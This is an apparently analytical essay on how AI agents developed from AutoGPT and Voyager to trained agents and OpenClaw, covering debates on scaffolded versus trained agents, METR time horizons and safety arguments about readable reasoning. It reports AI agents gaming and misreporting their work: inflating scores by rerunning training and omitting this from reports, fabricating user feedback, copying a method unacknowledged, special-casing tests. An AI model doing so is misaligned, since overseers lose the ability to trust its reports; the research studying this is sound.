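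Wang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of Voyager and counted how many different items it found. The number fell by 93% when the agent received tasks in random order, by 73% without the check for success, and by about 82% when GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 for writing programs. These tests separated the effects of the model and the scaffold within one game. Both effects were large, and neither a good scaffold nor a stronger model made up for weakness in the other.

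Voyager's success check worked better than AutoGPT's self-criticism, probably because it used facts from the game. When GPT-4 judged whether Voyager had made a shovel, it had data on what the agent was carrying. The check still failed sometimes, for example when GPT-4 did not treat spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

Voyager is the best evidence from 2023 that AI tools easily become agents, but it supports only a narrow version of that claim. Its programmers had fitted the scaffold closely to one game, Minecraft. The scaffold described the surroundings in text and offered ready-made commands for actions such as mining a block, so GPT-4 never had to interpret an image or control each movement. Failed attempts cost only model fees. Some of GPT-4's mistakes were also easy to detect because they produced error messages, which a web shop doesn't give when an agent buys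 the wrong product. For example, when GPT-4 tried to make an acacia axe, which does not exist in Minecraft, an error message led it to make a wooden axe instead.

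## The dispute over assembled and trained agents, 2023 to 2024

By mid-2023, many people who expected AI agents disagreed about how developers would make them. Developers could assemble an agent, as with AutoGPT, by putting a scaffold around a language model that had learned to answer requests but not to carry out long tasks. Or they could train the model itself to act. In end-to-end training, developers reward a model for the outcome of a whole task instead of having it imitate each step.

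Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka argued about this in the summer of 2023. Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team had just tested whether agents built on GPT-4 and Claude could earn money or copy themselves to new computers. Habryka ran LessWrong, a forum for debating AI risk. Neither thought AutoGPT worked yet.

### Christiano's case for readable steps

In July 2023, Christiano published an essay explaining why he wanted the evaluation team to reveal more about what agents could do. Some people worried that these details would help others build better agents. He replied that better agents might not be bad for safety, because agents assembled from language models were "an unusually safe way to build powerful AI systems".

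His main reason was how such an agent chooses its actions. AutoGPT prompts the model for one step at a time, and the model suggests something that a person who understood the goal would probably approve of. Entrepreneur-GPT's goals, for example, included increasing its net worth. An agent trained with rewards for a higher bank balance could learn to commit fraud whenever that raised the balance. The assembled agent relies on the model's prediction of what a sensible businessperson would do next, so nobody has to express the goal as a number that the agent can exploit.

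Christiano thought that even the models of 2023 would avoid plans that people consider unacceptable. ChaosGPT is mixed evidence for this, since it searched for weapons itself but its helper agent refused to research them.

Assembly also lets developers reach a given level of ability with a weaker model. Christiano feared that models might behave well in training while hiding other aims, and he thought this danger grew with the complexity of whatever developers optimise end to end. If people design how the parts connect, they can also read what passes between them and step in.

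These advantages apply when comparing systems of equal ability. Better scaffolds also raise ability, and Christiano conceded that progress on agents would draw more money into AI. He was unsure whether the net effect was good and advised against deliberately speeding up the development of agents.

### The price of waiting

Mowshowitz had warned of an "agent overhang" in April without estimating its size. Christiano shared this concern and offered some numbers. Companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models, and if they spent only millions on agents, a small later investment in agents could produce a sudden jump in what AI systems could do.

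He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. He also guessed that safety researchers would get about twice as much from an extra day once AI was very powerful as from a day in 2023. If c is the share of the time that comes back and v is the value of a later day relative to a day now, the net gain from speeding up by one day is

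c × v − 1

Christiano's guesses give 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the gain and the loss cancel out. He was open to values of c from 0 to 0.9, which give results from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. For governments, he expected the value of a day to double several more times as AI improved. If v is 4, speeding up by a day gives a net gain of one day even if only half of that day comes back. The result depends on two quantities that nobody had measured, so it fits his ambivalence better than a firm case for building agents early.

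He also doubted that secrecy would delay agents much. He wrote that AutoGPT and LangChain seemed to have "caught on before they actually work in practice", and that several people had developed such programs independently. Several users had likewise independently discovered chain of thought, the technique of having a model write out its reasoning before it answers, within two months of GPT-3's release. These examples support the attempt claim but also count against the ease claim, since people adopted AutoGPT and LangChain before they were useful.

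### Habryka's reply

Habryka answered that "Auto-GPT does not actually work" and that splitting tasks into steps people can understand improved results on almost nothing. He meant programs that start a separate process for part of a problem and feed its answer back to the main process, not chain of thought, which he regarded as good prompting. He had been looking for a non-cherry-picked task where such a program beat a good prompt, and had found none.

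The programmer who analyzed AutoGPT's prompt also found that calls between agents lost information and that the program worked without them. Another commenter offered Voyager, the Minecraft agent, as a counterexample, and Habryka agreed that it was a good one. The commenter added that end-to-end training is expensive, so for many tasks somebody would build a passable scaffold before anyone trained a model to do the work.

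Habryka suspected that elaborate scaffolds were important in large part because people outside OpenAI could write code around GPT-4 but could not freely retrain it. OpenAI could retrain it, and he expected the company to use a lot of reinforcement learning with a much simpler scaffold. If he was right, the popularity of scaffolds among hobbyists was a poor guide to how a laboratory would build an agent.

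He expected developers to place models in complicated, game-like environments and reward them for planning over long periods. In his view, this was among the worst ways to build agents, because the results would be hard to audit and to align with people's intentions. He already saw a milder version of the problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models using people's ratings of their replies. This method favours short replies, so it encourages models to do more of their planning where nobody can read it.

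They also disagreed about what language models had learned. Christiano believed that AI systems were becoming capable by copying the steps of human thought and combining them. As evidence, he cited how much better models did when they could write out their reasoning sentence by sentence. Habryka pointed to OpenAI's Codex, which often produced a whole solution at once, in a way that seemed alien to him as a programmer.

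### The forecasts

Each man said what he expected, although they never agreed on a bet:

| Subject | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of end-to-end training on performance | Marginal at most, probably smaller than that of human feedback | Large, though he was not very confident |
| Splitting tasks so that each part sees only some of the information | 50% chance that it obviously helps about as much as chain of thought | Had seen almost no task where it beat good prompting |
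| Written reasoning | Still readable on the surface after end-to-end training, and increasingly important for hard tasks | Less faithful as models improve, with more of the reasoning moving inside the model |

The forecasts about written reasoning partly agree. Christiano also expected written reasoning to become less faithful on questions of any fixed difficulty, because better models can answer them without writing out their reasoning. But he thought models would still need to reason in writing about questions at the limit of their ability.

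The forecasts about training contradict each other, but "marginal" and "large" are vague. Christiano's is easier to test because it compares end-to-end training with training on human feedback. If a model completed 20% of a set of tasks before training on human feedback and 35% afterwards, in the same scaffold, end-to-end training would have to add less than 15 percentage points for him to be right. The evaluation team had compared an early version of GPT-4 with the released one, but its study was too small to give a reliable figure.

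After the exchange, Christiano revised his essay to clarify that he was defending knowledge that helps people engineer better scaffolds, not progress in training agents end to end. This removed much of the conflict over safety, since he could now accept that trained agents might be hard to audit. But it made his argument depend on the forecast, because the safety of assembled agents would matter little if developers mostly trained their agents instead. Developers did turn to large-scale reinforcement learning, and Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describing it as the major new stage of training in 2025.

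### A tenfold reduction in risk

In 2023, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini classed AutoGPT, BabyAGI and Voyager as "language agents". They made the stronger claim that the rise of such agents should cut estimates of the risk that people lose control of advanced AI by "approximately one order of magnitude".

Their argument starts from the premise that goals are hard to express as rewards. In one experiment they cite, researchers wanted a system to stack a red toy brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The system instead learned to flip the red brick over. A language agent receives the instruction in English, and its model can distinguish flipping a brick from stacking it.

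An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Another system learned to open chests with keys where keys were scarce. When there were later many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys for their own sake. A language agent can read that keys are useful only for opening chests. Its goals, beliefs and plans are also stored as sentences, so a person or another program can check them for dangerous ones.

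Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimated the effect by taking four probabilities from Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and reducing three of them. Each row below gives a probability conditional on AGI existing and on the claims in the rows above it being true.

| | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Milder reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than equally capable unsafe ones | 40% | 4% | 20% |
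| Some systems meet situations in which they seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The large reductions make a catastrophe 200 times less likely, and the milder ones make it about five times less likely. The headline figure of tenfold lies between these results and does not come from either calculation. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say they find precise probabilities hard to assign, so the table is best read as an illustration of how quickly several reductions multiply.

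The estimates also combine the safety of language agents with the chance that developers will use them. A simple model separates the two. If q is the probability that advanced AI takes the form of language agents, a is the risk in that case, and the risk otherwise stays at 10%, the total risk is

q × a + (1 − q) × 10%

Even if language agents were perfectly safe, the probability q that developers choose them would have to be 90% to reduce the risk tenfold. If q is 50% and language agents carry a 1% risk, the total risk is 5.5%, slightly more than half the original 10%. The claim of a tenfold reduction therefore depends on great confidence that developers will choose language agents.

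Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini based that confidence on their view that language agents were more capable and easier to use than rival designs, and that governments, firms and consumers would prefer systems they could understand. They admitted that if agents built by reinforcement learning performed better, investment would shift towards them.

A commenter challenged them on this, predicting that developers would train special versions of language models to act. Kirk-Giannini replied that such a system was quite different from a language agent, and that less safe designs did not refute a claim about a safer one. The commenter accepted this but thought it would be hard to persuade enough people to use only the safer design. Like Christiano's clarification, the reply narrows the safety argument, which makes that argument easier to defend but the tenfold figure harder to defend.

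They also thought a model with secret goals of its own would struggle to pursue them inside a language agent, because nobody tells the model that its outputs control one. This is false for AutoGPT, whose standard prompt listed the commands the model could use. They argued more convincingly that a model that does not learn between requests would have to store any long-term plan in the agent's memory, where people could find it.

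### Where the agency comes from

A later essay on the future of language models drew the same contrast more carefully, distinguishing three sources of agency. A model may imitate a goal-driven person from its training text. Developers may select for agency through fine-tuning, which is further training on particular tasks. Or programmers may build the agency into a scaffold that states a goal, prompts the model for plans and carries them out.

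The essay favours scaffolding because it lets people read the system's deliberate reasoning and rewrite its goals. With fine-tuning, developers know which behaviour they rewarded but may not know what goal the model acquired. If the model inside a scaffold already has goals from fine-tuning, the scaffold's readable plans are less trustworthy, because the model may have a reason to misstate them.

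The essay nevertheless predicted that the best agents would combine both methods, and compared fine-tuning to training an employee and scaffolding to organising an office. It therefore proposed letting developers reward a model for truthful, helpful answers to individual requests, but not for achieving results in the outside world. For example, developers could train a model to summarise a firm's finances accurately, but not to maximise the firm's profits.

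The proposed limits also apply to scaffolds. If a developer tests a million automatically generated scaffolds on one task and keeps the best, that scaffold may pass information between its parts in ways that nobody designed or understands. Selecting a scaffold this way is also a form of training, even though the model hasn't changed.

The main objection is that a scaffold designed by people might perform worse than one that a computer optimises as a whole. It draws on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods which exploit more computation have repeatedly overtaken methods built on human knowledge. The essay replies that developers could limit the computer's search to readable scaffolds and might accept some loss of performance as a result. This requires restraint from firms that compete on performance, much as Mowshowitz's "Plan A" required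 restraint from everyone with access to a model.

Interest in assembled agents outlasted these early scaffolds. *Giving AIs safe motivations* includes "open agency", building more transparent agents out of opaque parts, among its safety methods. In *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, Zhang (2026) expects that the language models people use in the near future will be what programmers now call scaffolds.

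### Whether the text shows what drives the system

The safety case for assembled agents assumes that the text a system writes shows what drives its behavior. This is largely true of the information the system uses, since anyone who read AutoGPT's next prompt could see everything the scaffold had carried over. But the prompt does not show why the model then selects one action over another.

The trials of spring 2023 had already shown that an agent's report could be readable without being a reliable account of what the agent was doing. For example, one AutoGPT agent reported user feedback that it had never collected.

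Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini knew of experiments in which a hint in the question swayed a model's answer, but the model did not mention the hint in its reasoning. They were not very worried, because they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4 and because language agents would not receive such prompts. Later work weakens the second reason. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) reports that, even without planted hints, models sometimes answer yes both to "Is X bigger than Y?" and to "Is Y bigger than X?", and write a plausible argument each time. The rates of such contradictions reached 13% for some commercial models but were below 0.4% for two models that reason at length before answering.

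Reinforcement learning could make the problem worse. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an essay from the end of 2024, argues that rewarding a model only for its final answer does nothing to keep its written reasoning honest. The model might even learn to hide useful information in sentences that look like ordinary logic. According to the essay, assembled systems are relatively safe as long as the models inside them have not had this kind of training.

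Given two systems of equal overall capability, one of the essay's critics preferred a weaker model trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing over a stronger model that reasoned internally. The essay's author rejected the comparison, arguing that the priority should be to avoid dangerous levels of capability, and that developers could get models to reason in writing without this kind of training. The critic doubted that models built that way would be good enough to compete.

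OpenAI researchers tested part of this dispute in *Monitoring Monitorability*, published in December 2025. They measured how well a monitor could detect properties of a model's behaviour from its written reasoning. Most leading models were "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable", and reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale developers had then reached. Monitors that read the reasoning also did better than monitors that saw only the actions. So Habryka's fear that training would make agents unreadable had not come true by then, but the result does not guarantee that agents will stay readable under heavier training. It also does not establish what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini needed, because written reasoning can help a monitor catch misconduct without revealing everything that drives the system.

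### Two ways for a tool to become an agent

Assembling an agent does not change the underlying model. Anyone who can send requests to the model can write the scaffold that turns it into an agent, so a company cannot keep its model a tool by declining to build an agent itself. If assembled agents work well, the claim that tools are easy to turn into agents is true, and control over agents depends on thousands of programmers.

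Training a model to act changes the tool and requires computing power, practice tasks and access to the model's weights. For the most capable models, only a few companies have that access, and governments can supervise those companies more easily than they can supervise every programmer. If only trained agents work well, the ease claim is false and the training claim gains support.

Someone might object that a company that trains a model to act has built a new agent, not turned a tool into one. The objection is persuasive if the company designed the model to act from the start, but much less so if the company takes a chatbot it already sells and trains it further because customers want it to do more.

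Training and assembly can also be combined. In a comment on *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, Herd noted that companies were using reinforcement learning to teach models to answer difficult questions correctly, not to accomplish things in the world. But he argued that once a model is capable enough, a short instruction to keep pursuing a goal with the available software tools would make it an agent. People would do this, he said, because they want a system that does their work, "not one that just tells them what to do". In this case, a simple loop is enough to make the model an agent only because training has already made it capable.

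Christiano expected agents to become important but doubted the training claim, while Gwern had expected training to matter a great deal. To decide between them, researchers needed to compare versions of the same model with and without training to act, and in 2023 outsiders had access to almost no such pairs.

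## The same loop with models trained to act, 2024 to 2026

Today's agents still run in a loop much like AutoGPT's, but the models have changed far more than the loop has. During 2024, AI companies spent a growing share of their training budgets on reinforcement learning, and in the second half of the year agents began to finish long tasks consistently. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) traces the development of agents from BabyAGI and AutoGPT and concludes that this training made useful agents possible.

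In early 2024, StackBlitz tried to build a service that writes a complete app from a single request, but according to its chief executive, Eric Simons, the models' code was too inaccurate. The company tested newer models in the middle of the year and found them good enough, and the service became Bolt.new. StackBlitz's experience shows that better models mattered, but it doesn't show what had made them better.

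### Why imitation drifts

Around 2009, Stephane Ross, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a neural network to play the racing game SuperTuxKart by imitating his own driving. The car stayed on the road for a few seconds, then drifted to the side and fell off the track. More recordings did not help much. Ross drove well, so his recordings mostly showed what to do in the middle of the road and rarely how to get back from the edge. One small error put the network in a situation it had seldom seen, which made a second error more likely.

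A simplified calculation shows how much recovery matters. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and, once off course, never recovers. On average, it spends about 11 steps off course in a 50-step task and about 37 in a 100-step task. If it always recovers after one bad step, those averages fall to 0.5 and 1.

*Understanding AI* suggests that AutoGPT and BabyAGI drifted in the same way. The longer a run continued, the less it resembled anything in their models' training text.

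Ross and his adviser, Drew Bagnell, fixed this by training the network on corrections to its own driving. Ross let the network drive while he pressed the buttons he would have pressed if he were driving, then retrained it on those corrections after each lap. This gave the network examples of how to recover from its mistakes, and within a few laps it could stay on the track.

A language model can make too many different mistakes for anyone to correct it by hand in this way. Reinforcement learning replaces the human teacher with an automatic score. Understanding AI also describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities trained models on new problems by either imitation or reinforcement learning. Imitation usually worked faster on problems similar to the training examples. On unfamiliar problems, the models trained by imitation got worse as training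 went on, while those trained by reinforcement learning did almost as well as on familiar ones.

### One training cycle on a coding task

Suppose a calendar program crashes when a user asks for the date one year after 29 February. The developers of a model prepare a copy of the program, a description of the bug and a set of tests that the model cannot see. A training cycle could then run as follows:

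1. The scaffold sends the model the bug report. The model replies with a command, such as a search for the function that adds years. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output, and this continues until the model declares the bug fixed or runs out of steps.
2. The model attempts the task eight times from the beginning. Its replies involve some randomness, so the attempts differ.
3. A program runs the hidden tests on each result. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
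4. The training algorithm compares each reward r with the others. One common method calculates (r − m) / s, where m is the average reward and s the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If two attempts succeed, each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6.
5. The algorithm adjusts the model so that the text it wrote in the successful attempts becomes more likely and the text from the failed ones less likely. The cycle then repeats with other tasks.

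Under this method, a success scores higher on a task the model usually fails. If six of the eight attempts had succeeded, each success would have scored only about 0.6.

In one of the two successful attempts, the model might have changed the wrong function, run the program, read the error message and undone the change. Training strengthens that whole sequence, including the recovery, which published text usually leaves out.

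If all eight attempts fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing, which is one reason developers start with imitation. Training also strengthens any useless steps in a successful attempt, unless other attempts cancel them out. The score covers only what the tests check, so a model that writes a special exception for the one tested date gets the same reward as one that repairs the function.

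Long written reasoning makes this training more effective because it lets a model solve harder problems some of the time, which gives it more successes to learn from. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar model, R1, in January 2025 and described its training on mathematics and programming problems. As training continued, R1 wrote longer answers and began to stop and recheck its work. It had presumably seen phrases such as "wait" in human text, and reinforcement learning taught it when using them led to correct answers, whereas AutoGPT had only prompted its model to criticise itself.

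### A small loop with successive models

SWE-bench, a benchmark that Princeton University researchers released in 2023, compares models on this kind of work. Each task contains a real problem report from a public Python project, and the agent has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. A later version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks that programmers checked for clear descriptions and fair tests.

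In 2025, the benchmark's developers released mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold whose core is about 100 lines of Python, roughly the length of BabyAGI. It has no memory search, task list or helper agents. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it, and the output joins the conversation. The developers' ranking lists these results, among others, for models in this scaffold:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified tasks solved |
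|---|---|
| GPT-4o, version of November 2024 | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 74% |

The first and last rows differ by 52 percentage points. With 500 tasks, chance could move each score by about four points in either direction, and all three models used the same kind of loop, so neither luck nor the scaffold explains the difference. However, the problems and their solutions are public, so some of the gain may come from newer models having seen more of them in training.

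The models also differ in size, data and other training, so the table does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Comparing versions of one model is a fairer test of the training claim. Researchers at the cloud company Nebius did this in 2025 with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model that anyone can download and retrain. They first trained it to imitate its own successful attempts at software tasks, after which it solved 20% of SWE-bench Verified. Reinforcement learning on whole multi-step tasks then raised this to 39%.

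This is close to the comparison that was missing in 2023, and it supports the training claim. But it covers only one model and one kind of work, programming, which suits reinforcement learning unusually well because tests can score it automatically.

### What scaffolds still add

Better code around the model had also produced large gains before these models arrived. The Princeton group's SWE-agent (2024) gave the model commands suited to its weaknesses. One displayed a file about a hundred lines at a time, another returned short search results, and the editor rejected changes that broke the program's syntax. The researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, on 300 SWE-bench tasks:

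| How GPT-4 Turbo worked | Tasks solved out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One answer, based on files that a search program selected | 8 |
| A loop with ordinary computer commands | 33 |
| A loop with SWE-agent's commands | 54 |

Turning the model from a tool into a simple agent quadrupled the number of tasks it solved, and the specially designed commands let it solve another 21. This supports a modest version of the ease claim, that a scaffold makes the same model much more useful. But the best version still failed 82% of the tasks, and reaching that result took careful design. By late 2025, newer models did much better with only the ordinary commands, although on a different selection of tasks.

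In late 2024, Herd reassessed his 2023 forecast and blamed the slower progress mainly on the models, which had been poor at step-by-step reasoning and had struggled with web pages. He also thought companies had been more enthusiastic about improving models than about improving agents, and he expected faster progress now that large companies were turning to agents.

Longer context windows also help, because a scaffold no longer has to discard most of a run after a dozen steps. *AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 32 projects, such as building a board game in stages. Each project took an average of about 90 tool calls and a million tokens. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 56.5%, and the open models averaged 32.1%. An automated stand-in for the user told the agents which requirements they had missed, so the scores include some outside help.

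Commercial models performed best in their makers' own scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, did best with Anthropic's agent software. Li and colleagues call this a "home-field advantage" and recommend designing models and scaffolds together. If developers train a model inside a particular scaffold, the model may learn habits that suit that scaffold, and part of the agent's performance then depends on using the two together.

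### From four minutes to a working week

METR, which had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers, tracks progress over a longer period with a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Length here means how long the task takes a human, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that skilled professionals first attempt most of them. The average time of their successful attempts becomes the length of the task. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results.

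If t is the length of a task and h is the 50% time horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With b set to 1 for illustration, an agent with a horizon of four minutes has a 6% chance of completing a one-hour task. With a horizon of twelve hours, it has a 92% chance. The task length that it completes 80% of the time is then a quarter of its 50% horizon.

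Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, lists these approximate horizons from METR's work:

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

In November 2026, METR published a new estimate based on longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, by this measure, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

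The exact horizons are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR had few very long tasks at the time and had often guessed how long they would take a person. Even so, the bottom of that interval is about 80 times GPT-4's estimated horizon of four minutes. If GPT-4's true horizon were twice that estimate, it would still be about 40 times as long.

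The shape of the curve can also mislead. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed almost 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. The essay argues against drawing large conclusions from just 14 samples. METR (2026) reports that the choice of tasks often leaves estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

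The same ratio between two horizons can also represent different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The tenfold increase from GPT-4 to o1 lies mostly in this range, so it is weaker evidence of progress than the increase from o1 to GPT-5.2.

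The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and other errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Growth in time horizons sped up as companies expanded reinforcement learning, but without a sudden leap. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought that much more reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025, and noted that no such jump had occurred. *METR Time Horizons* later estimated growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted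 a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing costs. Tenfold growth a year means a doubling every 3.6 months, the same pace Faisal reports for November 2026, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

METR picks a suitable scaffold for each model, including commercial ones such as Claude Code, and fixes problems that would cause unfair failures. The horizons therefore measure what a model can do in a well-chosen scaffold, not the effect of training alone. Still, it is very unlikely that better scaffolds alone produced the gains, because programmers had worked hard on scaffolds for GPT-4 without getting near these results.

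### Where automatic scoring runs out

METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check, but real jobs often have neither. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

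The research group Epoch AI tested agents on a complete research project in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The agents were asked to invent a training method as good as SDPO, a method people had recently published in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, a strong existing method to improve on and no internet access. It had to think of an idea, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

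On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Its version also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye corrected for the slowdown and left out improvements that broke the task's limits. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both agents nevertheless reported success. They had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, although they had recognised in their notes that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Repeating runs can raise the best score even if the method being tested is useless. If chance makes scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5's final report mentioned the reruns only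 in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

AutoGPT had reported user feedback it never collected. The agents of 2026 did run their experiments, but their reports could mislead a reader just as badly, and the reader would need far more expertise to find the fault. Owen and Bye conclude that people would have to check all of the agents' research carefully, which makes the research less valuable.

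Newer models knew about the human method from their training data but still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly copying the method, without acknowledging that it had done so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. The agents therefore had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as coming up with a new one. Owen and Bye tested a single research problem, and they add that recent models scored far better than models would have a year earlier.

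*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two more case studies. Researchers gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and had that paper's authors judge the outcome. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results.

The gap is smaller in ordinary office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on jobs that Epoch's employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The best models met 65% of the requirements on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two that led Epoch's general index of AI ability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

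In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons that forecasters derive from METR's data with figures on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The figures cover different work, so the comparison does not prove METR's measurements wrong, but it is a reason not to read "a working week" as a week of any employee's job. METR says that its human times apply to a new hire or freelancer who does not know the project, and that agents do worse on messier tasks.

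### How the forecasts of 2023 turned out

Christiano had expected end-to-end training to improve agents marginally at most, while Habryka had expected a large effect. Habryka was closer, since reinforcement learning on whole tasks in the Nebius test almost doubled the success rate of a model that had already learned from its own successes. Habryka had also predicted that OpenAI would combine a lot of reinforcement learning with much simpler scaffolds, and mini-SWE-agent's results show how well simple scaffolds came to work.

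Christiano's full forecast compared end-to-end training with training on people's ratings. No published results settle that comparison for the leading models, because their makers do not release versions trained in only one of these ways. His error also looks smaller in fields where automatic rewards are harder to define than in programming and mathematics.

The forecasts about splitting tasks between separate processes are harder to score. Mini-SWE-agent did well without splitting, so fixing software bugs does not require it. But splitting could still help with other tasks, and Christiano had given it only a 50% chance of obviously helping.

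Christiano's prediction that written reasoning would stay readable on the surface held up better. OpenAI's researchers still found such reasoning fairly informative in late 2025, and Owen and Bye could tell from the agents' notes that both agents had knowingly inflated their scores. The same case gives some support to Habryka's worry, because the final reports left out or played down what the notes revealed.

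Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had admitted that investment would move away from assembled agents if trained ones performed better. The commenter was right to tell them that developers would train special versions of language models to act. Developers kept the scaffold, with its goals in plain English, but the model inside it was now trained with rewards, which the safety case for assembled agents had relied on avoiding.

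## Whether users chose agents once agents worked, 2025 to 2026

The preference claim is that people will choose agents over tools unless the agents are considerably worse. The agents of 2023 worked too poorly to test it. By late 2025, models trained to act had made the same kind of loop useful for some work, so the claim could be tested.

### OpenClaw

The closest repeat of the AutoGPT wave began in November 2025, when Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who had founded the document software company PSPDFKit, published an open-source agent. He renamed it several times, once after Anthropic complained that the name Clawdbot infringed its trademark. It became OpenClaw at the end of January 2026.

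OpenClaw runs continuously on its owner's computer, whereas AutoGPT worked on one run at a time. The owner messages OpenClaw through an app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, describes OpenClaw as built to act without waiting for a prompt. It is most useful with access to the owner's email, calendar, files and programs, while AutoGPT could do little beyond searching the web, handling files and running code.

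People can also extend OpenClaw with "skills", small packages of instructions, scripts and reference files for particular tasks. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre for automated decision-making, mentions skills for scheduling appointments, managing email, trading on financial markets and automating the owner's dating. OpenClaw has no language model of its own. Its owner connects it to Claude, one of OpenAI's GPT models or the Chinese model DeepSeek, so it is a scaffold, as AutoGPT is.

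Developers used OpenClaw to build websites from their phones, or to find and fix failing code while away from their desks. Freelancers and small businesses used it to research sales prospects, which people had also tried to use AutoGPT for.

By 2 March 2026, 98 days after its first release, OpenClaw had 247,000 stars on GitHub. AutoGPT had collected about 187,000 in more than three years. Stars are just bookmarks, though, and other counts from the same weeks are no better as evidence of use. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that someone built with OpenClaw, registered more than 1.5 million agents in under a week, according to Krebs on Security. The agents had posted a little over 100,000 messages, about one for every fifteen agents, so most had probably never posted anything.

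What owners let OpenClaw do is better evidence. Someone who connects an agent to a real inbox risks more than a hobbyist who spends a few dollars to watch AutoGPT plan a recipe. The owners' willingness to take that risk suggests that many expected practical benefits, although it doesn't show how often they got them.

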